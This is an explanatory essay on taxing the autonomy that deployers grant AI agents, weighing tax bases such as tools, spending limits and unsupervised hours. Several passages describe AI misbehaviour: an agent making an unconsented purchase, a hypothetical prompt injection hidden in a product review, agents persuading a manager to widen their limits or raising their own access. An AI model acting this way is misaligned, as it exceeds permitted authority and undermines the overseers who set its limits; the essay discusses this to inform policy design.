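# Taxing the autonomy granted to AI agents

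## Why a tax on AI risk needs something to measure

A tax on granted autonomy would charge companies for the freedom they give AI agents to act without a person's approval. It would aim to reduce the risk of people losing control of these agents by raising the cost of choices that add to that risk. Corrective taxes like this are an old tool of economics, but no government appears to levy one on AI autonomy.

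Suppose an online furniture shop gets two hundred customer emails a day, many of them asking for refunds, and brings in an AI agent to deal with them. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. This one can read order records, send emails and refund money to a customer's card. The shop is the deployer, meaning it puts the agent to work and sets what it may do. It might let the agent refund up to £50 and require a manager's approval for anything larger. The provider is the company that built and supplies the agent, but the shop chose the £50 limit and could raise it to £500 or remove it tomorrow.

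Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. A mild case in the shop would be an agent that keeps paying refunds after the manager has tried to stop it. The term also covers more serious cases, up to the catastrophe of AI systems turning on humanity that Faivre and Cen (2026) mention in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

### How a corrective tax works

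If the agent refunds people who never bought a sofa, the shop loses the money, so it has a good reason to be careful. But an agent with email and internet access can also do damage elsewhere, for instance by breaking into another firm's computers, and the shop may never pay for that. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders without compensation and isn't included in the price of whatever caused it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued, with factory smoke among his examples, that a tax can fix the problem. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, charges whoever causes the harm for its cost to outsiders.

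As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shop is choosing how many hours a day to let the agent run with nobody watching. The first hour is worth £10 to the shop, and the next four are worth £8, £6, £4 and £2, because the agent handles the most pressing emails first. Each hour has a private cost of £3, which is what the shop itself pays in fees and for mistakes. Each hour also has a one-in-a-million chance of doing £2 million of damage to other people, which gives an expected external cost of £2.

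Without a tax, the shop runs the agent for four hours. The fourth hour brings in £4 and costs the shop £3, while a fifth would bring in only £2. But the fourth hour also causes outsiders to lose £2, so the shop gains £1 while everyone together is £1 worse off. A tax of £2 an hour raises the shop's cost for the fourth hour to the full £5, so it stops after three hours.

Three hours a day still carry £6 of expected harm, but the tax does not deter them because the work done in them is worth more than its full cost. The rate also has to roughly match the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more hour adds. At 50p an hour, the shop would carry on for four hours as before. At £4, it would stop after two and give up a third hour that was worth £6 against a full cost of £5.

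### Taxing a risk that nobody can meter

The hard part is estimating that £2. For some harms, a government can make a decent estimate. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wants Britain to charge self-driving cars for the congestion they may cause. Realtid's Swedish news article *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* ("Should AI be taxed when it replaces people?") gives the proposed rate as about 88 pence a mile. Engineers can time journeys and work out what delay costs. But because the charge is per mile, it would also apply on empty roads, where a car delays nobody.

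The expected harm from severe loss of control is much harder to estimate, because there is no long record of past losses for an actuary to average. Faivre and Cen describe the capability, the probability and the expected harm as "inherently speculative". Taxing companies only after harm occurs would avoid the need for an estimate. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, suggests something similar for smaller harms, a tax penalty when an AI system defames someone or discriminates by race. That could work where somebody notices the harm and the company can afford the bill. But a furniture shop could not pay for a catastrophe, and a tax charged afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

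So the tax has to fall on something an inspector can measure beforehand. Economists call the taxed quantity the tax base, and a base that stands in for a harm nobody can measure directly is a proxy.

Two proxies for the same harm can encourage different behaviour. Faivre and Cen give the example of the data centres that run AI, which strain local electricity supplies. A tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages its owner to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier, more predictable demand. They find the same with tax credits for companies that pay artists whose work goes into training AI models. A credit based on the total paid favours a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of artists paid favours many small ones.

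Taxing a proxy also misprices harm. Using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, but a flat tax per gallon ignores the difference. Similarly, an hour of running unwatched is close to harmless when an agent can only sort emails into folders, but riskier when it can move money. A flat tax of £2 an hour would overcharge a shop whose agent sorts emails and undercharge one whose agent moves money.

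What makes a proxy good enough? Faivre and Cen set three conditions for the base of a corrective tax:

- It must be verifiable from records, data or reporting.
- It should approximate the harmful activity, or be the closest thing to it that anyone can measure.
- The taxpayer must still be able to reduce it.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A tax on a model that a company finished training last year might meet the other two, but it can't undo the training. In practice, the problem is more often that a measure meets one of the first two conditions but not the other. Utilities already meter electricity to the kilowatt-hour, for example, but an inspector can learn almost nothing from the reading about whether anyone can stop an AI agent.

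Companies may respond to a tax by cutting the taxed activity, switching to something else, or passing the cost on to customers. All of these can reduce harm, but switching helps only if the substitute is less harmful on balance. If the shop avoids a tax on unwatched hours by paying someone to click "approve" all day without reading, it no longer has to report those hours, but the danger is unchanged.

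### Profits as a stand-in for catastrophe

Faivre and Cen count loss of control among AI's possible externalities and class it as a catastrophic risk, alongside severe misuse such as making biological weapons. They make the standard argument that private companies collect the gains from the most advanced models while society and future generations share the danger. They add that the risk does harm even if no catastrophe happens, because people live with the fear of one and spend money on precautions.

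Their remedy, though, does not fit their own conditions well. For the risks of very large models, including catastrophic ones, they suggest taxes on excess profits, those above some ordinary level. They concede that such a tax does not price particular harms at the margin. A company with £1 billion of excess profit would owe the same whether its agents needed approval for every payment or for none, so the tax gives it no reason to prefer the safer arrangement. The tax also might not reach the companies that matter most. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading American developers, are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. If so, an excess-profit tax would collect nothing from them either.

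One defence of an excess-profit tax is that some harms are too diffuse to trace to any one use of a model. Faivre and Cen also distrust the obvious alternative, a tax that begins above a certain model size or amount of training computation, because developers would redesign their models to stay just below the threshold. An excess-profit tax might also raise money for regulators, which is a respectable reason to have one but a different purpose from making loss of control less likely.

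### What current proposals would tax

Most proposals for taxing AI address how governments will fund themselves if software replaces workers who used to pay tax, rather than the risks AI poses. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a research brief from the American policy institute, puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Four tax bases recur in these proposals.

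Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Providers already count them to bill customers, which makes them convenient to tax. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), both Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, have proposed a token tax. Steyer's would charge large AI companies a fraction of a cent per unit of data and put the money into a public investment fund. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports that the Oxford professor Ben Ansell has proposed an international version to capture part of the value that AI models create. But token counts are a poor measure of risk. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* notes that less efficient models generate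 far more tokens for the same task. An agent that only drafts emails could therefore owe more tax than one with access to a bank account, simply because it generates more tokens.

Compute, the amount of computation used to train and run a model, is a more plausible measure of risk. The EU's AI Act already uses it as a rough indicator of a model's capability and imposes extra safety duties, though not a tax, above a threshold. Economists who discuss taxing compute are mostly concerned with growth and revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, advise against taxing compute for now and compare the idea to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

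Another group of proposals would tax revenue or company value. Ramzanali lists a tax on AI companies' revenue and a windfall profits tax. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill in the US Congress that would start a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares.

Other taxes are based on worker displacement. Ramzanali's list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for each worker displaced. Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, told Transformer about a related scheme in which a company would pay tax on an imputed wage, roughly what it would have paid the workers the technology replaced.

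A few of these ideas are corrective in Pigou's sense. Faivre and Cen cite work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who want to tax automation because each company that lays off staff ignores the spending that other businesses lose as a result. But the harm this tax targets is a fall in consumer demand, which would happen even if every AI system obeyed its instructions perfectly.

The British debate in autumn 2026 has much the same focus. In November the Saudi newspaper Okaz relayed a Daily Telegraph report that the Treasury was studying taxes on owning or operating AI systems and on services that robots perform, as well as higher taxes on profits and capital gains. The reported motive is the loss of income tax and National Insurance if jobs disappear, although a tax on operating AI systems sounds close to a tax on autonomy. The talks are at an early stage and nothing has been decided.

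The government's own documents are more cautious. The Telegraph report said the discussions took place within the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the technology department set up in June 2026 under the economist Simon Johnson. The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), includes public finances among the outcomes the institute will model, but names no AI tax and states that the institute does not set policy. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. Ansell is also concerned with public finances, and in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026) he treats the erosion of the tax base as the large question that the British press overlooked in his proposals.

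### Permissions as a candidate

None of these taxes would reward the furniture shop for keeping its £50 limit. Its token use, computing bill, revenue and staff numbers could all be the same with or without the limit.

The limit itself is therefore a candidate for the tax base, along with the other permissions that a deployer gives an agent. Permissions meet the condition that the taxpayer can reduce them, since the shop can lower a refund limit in a minute. They also seem close to the harm, at least where the software enforces them, because an agent with no way to pay out money cannot overpay. It is far less clear whether an inspector could verify them, because the settings are inside the shop's own systems, which tax authorities do not routinely inspect.

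Faivre and Cen also give an argument against starting with the shop. When a harm is hard to reverse, they prefer to put the price on production rather than later use. Severe loss of control is about as irreversible as a harm can be, which favours taxing the companies that build the models. But two shops can run the same model, one with a £50 limit and the other with none, and a tax on building the model would not reflect that difference.

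Nobody seems to have worked out a levy on permissions in any detail. Ramzanali's 34 headings include a robotaxi tax and a surveillance advertising tax, but none covers what an agent is allowed to do. The closest Faivre and Cen come is a passing mention of "high-risk deployments" as a possible base for a levy to fund oversight. Anyone who wants to tax permissions must first decide what counts as a permission.

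## What granted autonomy means

Granted autonomy is the set of permissions a deployer gives an agent to act without a person's approval. For the furniture shop's agent, it covers the order records, the emails and refunds up to £50. A £400 refund falls outside it because a manager has to approve the refund, even though the agent makes the payment.

Four other facts about the same agent are easy to mistake for its granted autonomy:

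- Capability is what the model can do under ideal conditions. The shop's model may be able to write software that breaks into a bank, though nobody there will ever ask for it.
- Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use, such as giving in to customers who write in capital letters.
- Effective access is what the technical set-up lets the agent do, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. If the £50 limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, and its password for the payment service works for any sum, its effective access includes a refund of £5,000.
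- Exercised autonomy is what the agent in fact does without approval. If it paid no refund above £30 last month, it exercised less than the shop granted.

An AI system's permissions, its ability at long tasks, and how closely it is supervised can't be inferred from one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system with broad permissions that does badly at long tasks, and a highly capable system under close supervision. A tax on granted autonomy would charge more for the first than for the second, which is a strange result unless permissions matter a great deal to the risk.

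### Three factors outside the model

The definitions of capability and propensity above follow *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Stix and colleagues say that a framework built on those two properties would be ideal but can't be built yet, because researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, what smaller skills make those up, and how much of each would be dangerous. They focus instead on three factors outside the model, which people can change today.

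A system's deployment context is the combination of its task and the place where it does that task. A system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps to aim weapons both work for the military, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, such as internet access or the means to run code. Permissions are the system's authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances.

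Stix and colleagues explain the difference between an affordance and a permission with the example of a social media site, which also applies to the shop. Suppose the agent can log in to the shop's account to read complaints but isn't permitted to post. It has the affordance to post without the permission. If the shop instead authorises the agent to post but never gives it a login, the agent can't post because it lacks the affordance.

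A tax on permissions alone would charge the shop for that useless authorisation, which is slightly unfair. The agent with a login and no permission is more worrying, since it is safe only if something stops it from posting. Stix and colleagues are a little unclear about what would stop it, because they describe a permission both as what a system is authorised to do and as whether its developers have enabled it to act. A manager can forbid posting with one sentence in a policy document, but the agent will still be able to post until someone changes the software.

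Permissions also vary greatly in how much they allow. An agent allowed to run any code on a machine can do almost anything the machine can do, and Stix and colleagues point out that such an agent can act without its overseer's knowledge.

These three factors would only let a tax authority describe an agent's autonomy, not measure it. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to check whether a task needs each affordance and to cut each permission to the minimum, which security engineers call least privilege. They distinguish high-stakes contexts from others but offer no scale that would rank a £500 refund limit above a £50 one.

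### Ranking agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, do offer a ranking. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. For the shop's agent, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | How the shop would handle its emails |
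|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff answer customers and call on the agent for drafts. It sends and pays nothing without approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and agent divide the inbox between them, and staff can take over any case. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the inbox and asks staff for advice. They can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or when an action needs sign-off, such as a refund above £50. |
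| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case. Staff can read its logs and press an emergency stop. |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. They imagine giving an agent the same model, tools, computer and request at every level of autonomy. The request is to help the user understand generative AI's economic impact in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. At Level 5, the agent plans the work, downloads the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report.

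If Feng and colleagues are right, the shop can move its agent down a level of autonomy without changing the model. But they accept that capability influences autonomy, and an agent too weak to finish a job alone will keep asking for help whatever its settings.

Their own proposed test still depends on capability. An examiner first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more help in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns a level according to the help it needed. A clumsy agent with unlimited permissions would get a low level, although a tax on permissions should rate it high. This problem is common. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

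The ranking is also coarse. The shop is at Level 4 today and would stay there with a £500 limit, since a manager would still approve the largest refunds. A government could charge a fixed fee for each level, but it would have to set the amounts arbitrarily, because the ranking doesn't measure how much more autonomous Level 4 is than Level 2.

An agent's level of autonomy also doesn't measure what it is able to do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power. They call this power agency and treat it separately from autonomy, and several later frameworks make a similar distinction. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts their five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, which cover the tools an agent can use and the information it can see. *Risks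 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly separates an agent's "action space" from its autonomy.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may act. On its scale from A0 to A4, an agent at A2 needs approval for every consequential action, one at A3 acts alone within set bounds, and one at A4 can also delegate authority to other agents. An agent with the power to pay refunds could be at A2 in one shop and A3 in another.

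Granted autonomy combines the two ideas. It grows when the shop gives the agent a new tool to use freely or drops the approval rule for a tool the agent already had. The shop therefore has to record the degree of freedom for each action. A four-step scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, would suit this. As Lassiter and Bent describe it, the system either recommends, acts after approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. Large refunds would be on the second step and emails on the fourth.

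### Profiles, a legal threshold and a number

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment, ranked from 0 to 5 according to how much control the agent has over that environment and how much the environment matters to people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets the same autonomy rank as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with tools such as a web browser. A tax based on the autonomy rank alone would treat the two the same, even though AlphaGo scores 1 on efficacy and Claude scores 3.

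This gives each agent four ranks, with no formula for combining them. The autonomy ranks also describe what a system can do without oversight, which isn't always what a deployer has allowed. The shop's agent is hard to place on the efficacy scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise simulated environments, those an agent can affect only through people, and physical ones. An agent that refunds a customer's card moves real money with no person in between and touches no physical object. But they also point out that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, which helps the case for taxing permissions.

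The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the definition doesn't specify any levels. In its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. According to Reed Smith's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the definition excludes systems under full manual control and includes those with some independence. The phrase therefore sets a threshold, which the shop's agent exceeds with or without a refund limit.

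Autonomy also comes up for the general-purpose models that agents run on. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* lists the level of autonomy and tool use as relevant factors. Either could put a model in the Act's systemic-risk class, according to *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, by another law firm, ECIJA. But that classification applies to the model, and the shop's choice of limit wouldn't change it.

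*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a numerical measure. It represents a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and individual systems below those. The "blast radius" between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains the two actions' systems, counting the whole company as 0, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitive systems.

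Suppose the shop's inbox and order records both belong to customer service, which is at depth 1. The distance between them is 2^−3, or 0.125, before any multiplier. The payment service belongs to finance, so the smallest unit containing both it and the inbox is the whole company, and the distance between them is 2^−1, or 0.5. The top multiplier would double that to 1. The higher figure reflects the idea that an agent working across distant parts of a company can combine permissions that look harmless individually.

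Parisel wrote the formula for security engineers, and it is useful to them, but it would make a poor tax base. It doesn't include sums of money, so removing the £50 limit would leave the result unchanged. The company also draws its own tree, so it could lower its tax by moving payments into customer service.

### Four difficult agents

An agent that must ask for approval before each action has zero granted autonomy, so its tax is also zero, even if it has a bank account, a web browser and a company's whole customer database. That seems right unless the approvals are what Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping".

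It also matters whether an agent asks for approval because it was trained to or because software requires it. Stix and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained its agent Operator to seek consent before irreversible actions, yet it made a purchase for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option. Training only makes an agent likely to ask, whereas software can block a payment until someone approves it. The approver must also be a person. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions an agent's user can be another AI system, so a company could run a Level 1 agent with a second agent approving everything it does.

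A tax on unwatched hours would fall heavily on an agent that runs for days in a sealed sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no outside connection, even though the agent can hardly harm outsiders while the seal holds. The agent writes and runs code without approval, which puts it at Level 5. Feng and colleagues think Level 5 may be justifiable in such an environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give simulated environments lower efficacy ranks for the same degree of control. The definition should be amended so that, for tax purposes, a permission counts only if the agent can use it to affect something outside the sandbox. This would give companies a reason to use sandboxes, but also a reason to claim that environments are sandboxes when they aren't sealed.

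Suppose an engineer mistypes a network setting, and the agent in the sandbox can reach the internet. Its effective access and the risk are now far larger, but nobody has granted it anything, so its written permissions are unchanged. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it has gained an affordance without a permission. This is the worst of the four cases for the definition, because a tax on written permissions would collect nothing extra and would give the company no reason to look for the mistake.

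The fourth agent gets wider permissions by asking for them. It writes to the shop's manager every week to say that customers are tired of waiting and a £500 limit would help, and she eventually agrees. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions, and Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about users who have stopped paying attention. The definition covers this case because the manager did raise the limit, so granted autonomy rises and the tax rises with it. The owner might also notice the larger bill and ask her why she raised the limit.

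The persuasive agent weakens the claim that autonomy is separable from capability. The two may be separate when the shop installs the agent, but a persuasive model could end up with wider permissions than a less persuasive one that started with the same settings. Apollo Research's summary of its report *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes people who hand over too much from AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities to expand their own access. If an agent broke into the settings and raised the limit itself, nobody would have granted it the extra autonomy, so a tax on written permissions would miss it, just as it misses the mistyped setting.

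### Written permission or effective access

Written permission would be the easiest basis for a tax statute, because a company can list and date its permissions and an inspector can ask for the list. But the tax would miss autonomy granted by accident, and companies could lower their bills with written limits that they don't enforce. A shop could write "£50 maximum" in its agent's instructions, give the agent a payment password that works for any amount, and pay less tax for the same risk.

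Effective access is more closely tied to the harm, but it is often unknown. Parisel cites a classic result by the computer scientists Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is generally difficult to decide whether someone who lacks a right could acquire it, unless the system's rules are specially restricted. Groups of agents make this harder. If the shop's email agent can write to a file that a finance agent reads, Parisel's conservative measure of "effective autonomy" may count the finance agent's actions in the email agent's total, even though the email agent may have no way to command it. Changing only the finance agent could therefore change the email agent's total.

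Taxing effective access would also discourage companies from looking for it. If a company hired testers to find hidden routes through its systems, the routes they found would raise its tax bill. And a company can't reduce access it doesn't know about, so the tax base would often fail Faivre and Cen's condition that the taxpayer can reduce it.

Taxing exercised autonomy would avoid some of this, because logs can record what an agent did. But the tax would not cover dangerous permissions that the agent has not used yet, and those may be the ones that lead to a rare catastrophe.

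The best option is probably a compromise in which the statute taxes permissions but recognises a limit only where software enforces it. A £50 limit that exists only in the agent's instructions would not count, and an approval rule would count only if the software holds the payment until a person clicks to approve it. The mistyped network setting would be taxable too, since nothing blocked the agent, although the company couldn't declare it until somebody noticed. The government could charge back tax only on errors that an inspector finds before the company does, so that companies still have an incentive to look for them. The tax would still miss influence through other agents, security holes that nobody has found, and requests that people approve without reading.

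The tax base is a list of permissions, but a tax rate has to be applied to a quantity. Some lists are easy to rank. A shop that gives its agent a £500 limit has granted more autonomy than an otherwise identical shop with a £50 limit, because the higher limit allows everything the lower one does. But if one agent may pay small refunds and another may publish on the company's website, the definition doesn't settle which has more autonomy. To tax both, a tax authority would need a unit for each kind of permission.

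## Four kinds of permission and how each could be taxed

The shop's settings for its agent fall into four groups: which tools it may use, how much money it may spend, how long it may run before somebody checks its work, and how many copies may run at once. No published proposal seems to set a taxable unit for any of them. But researchers have measured agents' tools and running times for other purposes, and tax designers could use some of their methods.

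### Tools and code

The obvious unit to tax is the tool. The shop's agent has three, for order records, email and refunds, so at £10 a tool the shop would owe £30. Each tool gives the agent another way to affect the world, and therefore to do damage. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, mentions agents that deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these accidents to tools for irreversible actions.

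But taxing the number of tools fails when one of them is a command line, where the agent types instructions straight to the computer. With a command line, it can open files, write and run programs, and contact other machines unless something blocks the connection. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. Opus 4.8 scored 45% with a catalogue of 60 specialised tools and 69% with only a command line. GPT-5.5 improved by almost as much. At £10 a tool, a company would owe £600 for the catalogue and £10 for the command line, although the command line lets an agent do far more.

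Taxing each use of a tool would be little better. The models used tools about as often with the command line as with the catalogue, roughly 13 or 14 times in a typical task. But a typical use of the command line contained four commands, and more than a quarter of uses contained a loop or something like it, which can repeat a step many times. A tax on tokens would also favour the command line, because Opus 4.8 used an average of 264,000 tokens a task with it and 945,000 with the catalogue.

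Agents that rely on a command line are common, at least in programming. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes test software with fifteen tools, of which a model typically uses two, a command line and an editor.

So a tax would have to grade tools instead of counting them. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether they work in one narrow setting or a general one. A tool for sending cryptocurrency is narrow, while a tool for controlling a web browser is general. General tools made up about 14% of the collection but 45% of downloads, so a flat charge per tool would undercharge the few that agents probably use most. (Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since Stein could not see whether anyone ran the tools afterwards.)

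An agent's environment matters as well as its permissions. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency's account of a workshop with about 140 experts, includes a grid that sorts tools by what they let an agent do (only read, make limited changes or change anything) and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted code repository can change a lot but encounters little untrusted material, while a research agent on the open web encounters plenty of it but can only read. An agent with unrestricted use of a computer in an untrusted environment combines broad power to make changes with high exposure to untrusted material.

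NIST also lists reversibility as a way to classify tools. A tax authority could combine reach and reversibility in a scale like this:

| Class | What the agent may do without approval | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read, calculate or write drafts | Looks up an order |
| 1 | Change things in a sandbox that has few outside connections and that the company can restore | Tests new code for the website |
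| 2 | Take particular actions outside through a narrow tool | Emails a customer |
| 3 | Act freely outside | Browses the web with the shop's passwords, or runs any code on a connected computer |

A perfectly sealed sandbox would be in Class 0, since nothing the agent does there reaches anyone else. A narrow tool whose effects nobody can undo, such as one that sends cryptocurrency, would go up a class.

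Reversibility is a hard test to apply, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool uses and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the shop's agent does all day. A strict rule would put the shop's email tool in the same class as unrestricted code execution. To avoid that, the law would have to base the tax on how much harm remains after someone has tried to put things right, which is a matter of opinion.

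Companies would also dispute the classes. In Stein's study, a language model sorted the tools, and human experts who checked its work agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, but only 72% of the time on whether it is narrow or general. With money at stake, companies could appeal many of the cases where the experts and the model disagreed.

The scale fails for general-purpose tools because their risk depends on what the agent does with them. Stein points out that an agent with a browser can download a file it needs or a piece of malware. A shop that wants its agent to log in to a courier's website and check delivery times would pay the same Class 3 rate as one whose agent browses the internet freely.

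Agents can also make their own tools, which no list includes. Mak and colleagues encouraged their models to save useful programs for later, and Opus 4.8 wrote 32 of them during one set of 480 tasks. Stein expects that monitoring published tools will stop being useful if agents build their own while working. An agent that can run any code on a connected computer therefore belongs in Class 3, however short its list of tools. A company that wants a lower class for its agent could isolate it or restrict it to a fixed catalogue of tools. Mak and colleagues recommend much the same for security reasons.

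### Tools that are riskier together

Reading the open web is in Class 0 and paying refunds is in Class 2, but an agent that can do both is riskier than either class suggests. Suppose a stranger posts a furniture review with hidden text telling AI agents to refund a certain card. An agent that can only read could not pay the refund, and one that can pay refunds but reads only the shop's own records would never see the text. More generally, Stein argues that an agent is more likely to encounter malicious instructions on the open web, and can follow them only if it has a tool for acting.

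Similarly, access to customer records is fairly harmless until the agent can also email outsiders, because it can then leak the records.

Some combinations of tools let an agent widen its own permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that an agent able to open cloud computing accounts and manage passwords and keys could allocate resources to itself or raise its own level of access. If each tool were classified separately for tax, both might fall in Class 2, but together they let an agent obtain almost everything in Class 3.

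A statute could not price every combination, since 60 tools make 1,770 pairs alone. It could name a few dangerous combinations, such as reading untrusted material and making payments, and raise the class of any agent that has one. The class would then apply to the whole agent rather than to each tool. The rule would also have to cover agents that work together. Otherwise the shop could give one agent the browser and another the power to issue refunds, and let them email each other.

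### Money

Financial authority could be taxed per £1,000 that an agent may spend in a day without approval. A limit on single payments isn't enough, because if the shop's agent paid a £50 refund for each of its two hundred daily emails, it would hand out £10,000 a day without exceeding that limit.

The shop would bear most of that loss itself, and a loss it bears itself is no reason for a corrective tax. An agent's money matters to outsiders because of what the agent can buy with it, including things it could not get through its other permissions. An agent that has no way to run code could rent a server and run code there. The number of agents that can pay for things is probably growing fast. Stein counted 47 published packages of payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many regulators worry particularly about cryptocurrency, which offers fewer ways to reverse a payment,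 so a tax might count each £1,000 of it as more than £1,000.

The tax could apply either to the agent's spending limit or to what it actually spends. Actual spending is easier to find because it is already in the shop's accounts. But suppose the agent may spend £5,000 a day and usually spends £300. A fault or a hijacker could make it spend the full £5,000 tomorrow, yet a tax on actual spending would have charged the shop only for the usual £300. Such a tax would also give the shop a reason to refuse refunds it owes.

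Electricity suppliers have a similar problem with data centres that reserve more power than they use. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contracted, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The same rule applied to the agent would tax the shop on at least £4,250 of its £5,000 limit. The shop could then save money by cutting the limit to £400, with almost no effect on its ordinary work. The tax is meant to encourage such cuts, so the limit seems the better base.

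A unit based on daily spending doesn't capture what an agent commits the shop to through contracts. An agent allowed to sign a three-year warehouse lease at £2,000 a month can commit the shop to £72,000 while spending little or nothing that day. The limit should therefore cover commitments as well as payments, counted up to the earliest date the shop can get out of them. Daily spending also misses losses from sales, since an agent that sets prices can lose the shop £5,000 by giving away ten sofas worth £500 each without any money leaving the shop's account.

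Permission to hire people is harder to value. For £30, an agent might pay someone to collect a parcel, photograph a building or open an account under their own name. The risk comes from what the person can do for the agent, so the fee is a poor measure of it. This permission therefore probably belongs with the tools in Class 3, with a separate charge for the money.

### Time between reviews

Unsupervised runtime, the time an agent acts between human reviews of its work, could be taxed by the hour. A mistake that a manager would catch in ten minutes can repeat all night if she has gone home, and the agent may build further work on top of it. A longer gap between reviews also gives an agent pursuing the wrong goal more time to achieve it before anyone notices.

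Anthropic has a working version of such a clock. It times each "turn" by its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A typical turn takes about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

A tax based on that clock would have a gap, because the clock restarts with each turn even if nobody has checked the last one. If a timer starts each new job, an agent could work all weekend in five-minute turns that no person looked at. For tax purposes, the clock should run until a person reviews the work. It could pause while the agent is waiting for an answer and can't act, but it should keep running while the agent is ready to respond to the next email.

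Feng and colleagues describe user involvement ranging from direct control to light supervision, and the tax would need to set the point between them at which involvement counts as a review.

A strict rule would recognise only the approval of individual actions. But Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve less and interrupt more. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, and it argues against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from looser rules, but the strict rule would still tax an engineer who is watching the agent as much as one who has left it unattended.

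A loose rule that accepted anyone with a stop button as a supervisor would be worse, because one employee could then count as supervising five hundred agents. A reasonable middle course would recognise a review only if a person looks at what the agent has done since the last review, can stop the agent, and spends long enough to have plausibly read the record.

Even with a good definition, hours don't measure how much an agent does. Anthropic admits that the length of a turn is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. More capable models may finish the same work sooner, and an agent can start sub-agents that work on parts of the job at the same time. The company also offers a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast, and an hour of it would be taxed the same as an hour of the slower version.

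The tax could count steps instead. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. But a single step can be a command that repeats an action a thousand times, so a count of steps has the same weakness as a count of tool uses. A count of hours is crude, but it avoids this problem because the length of an hour is fixed.

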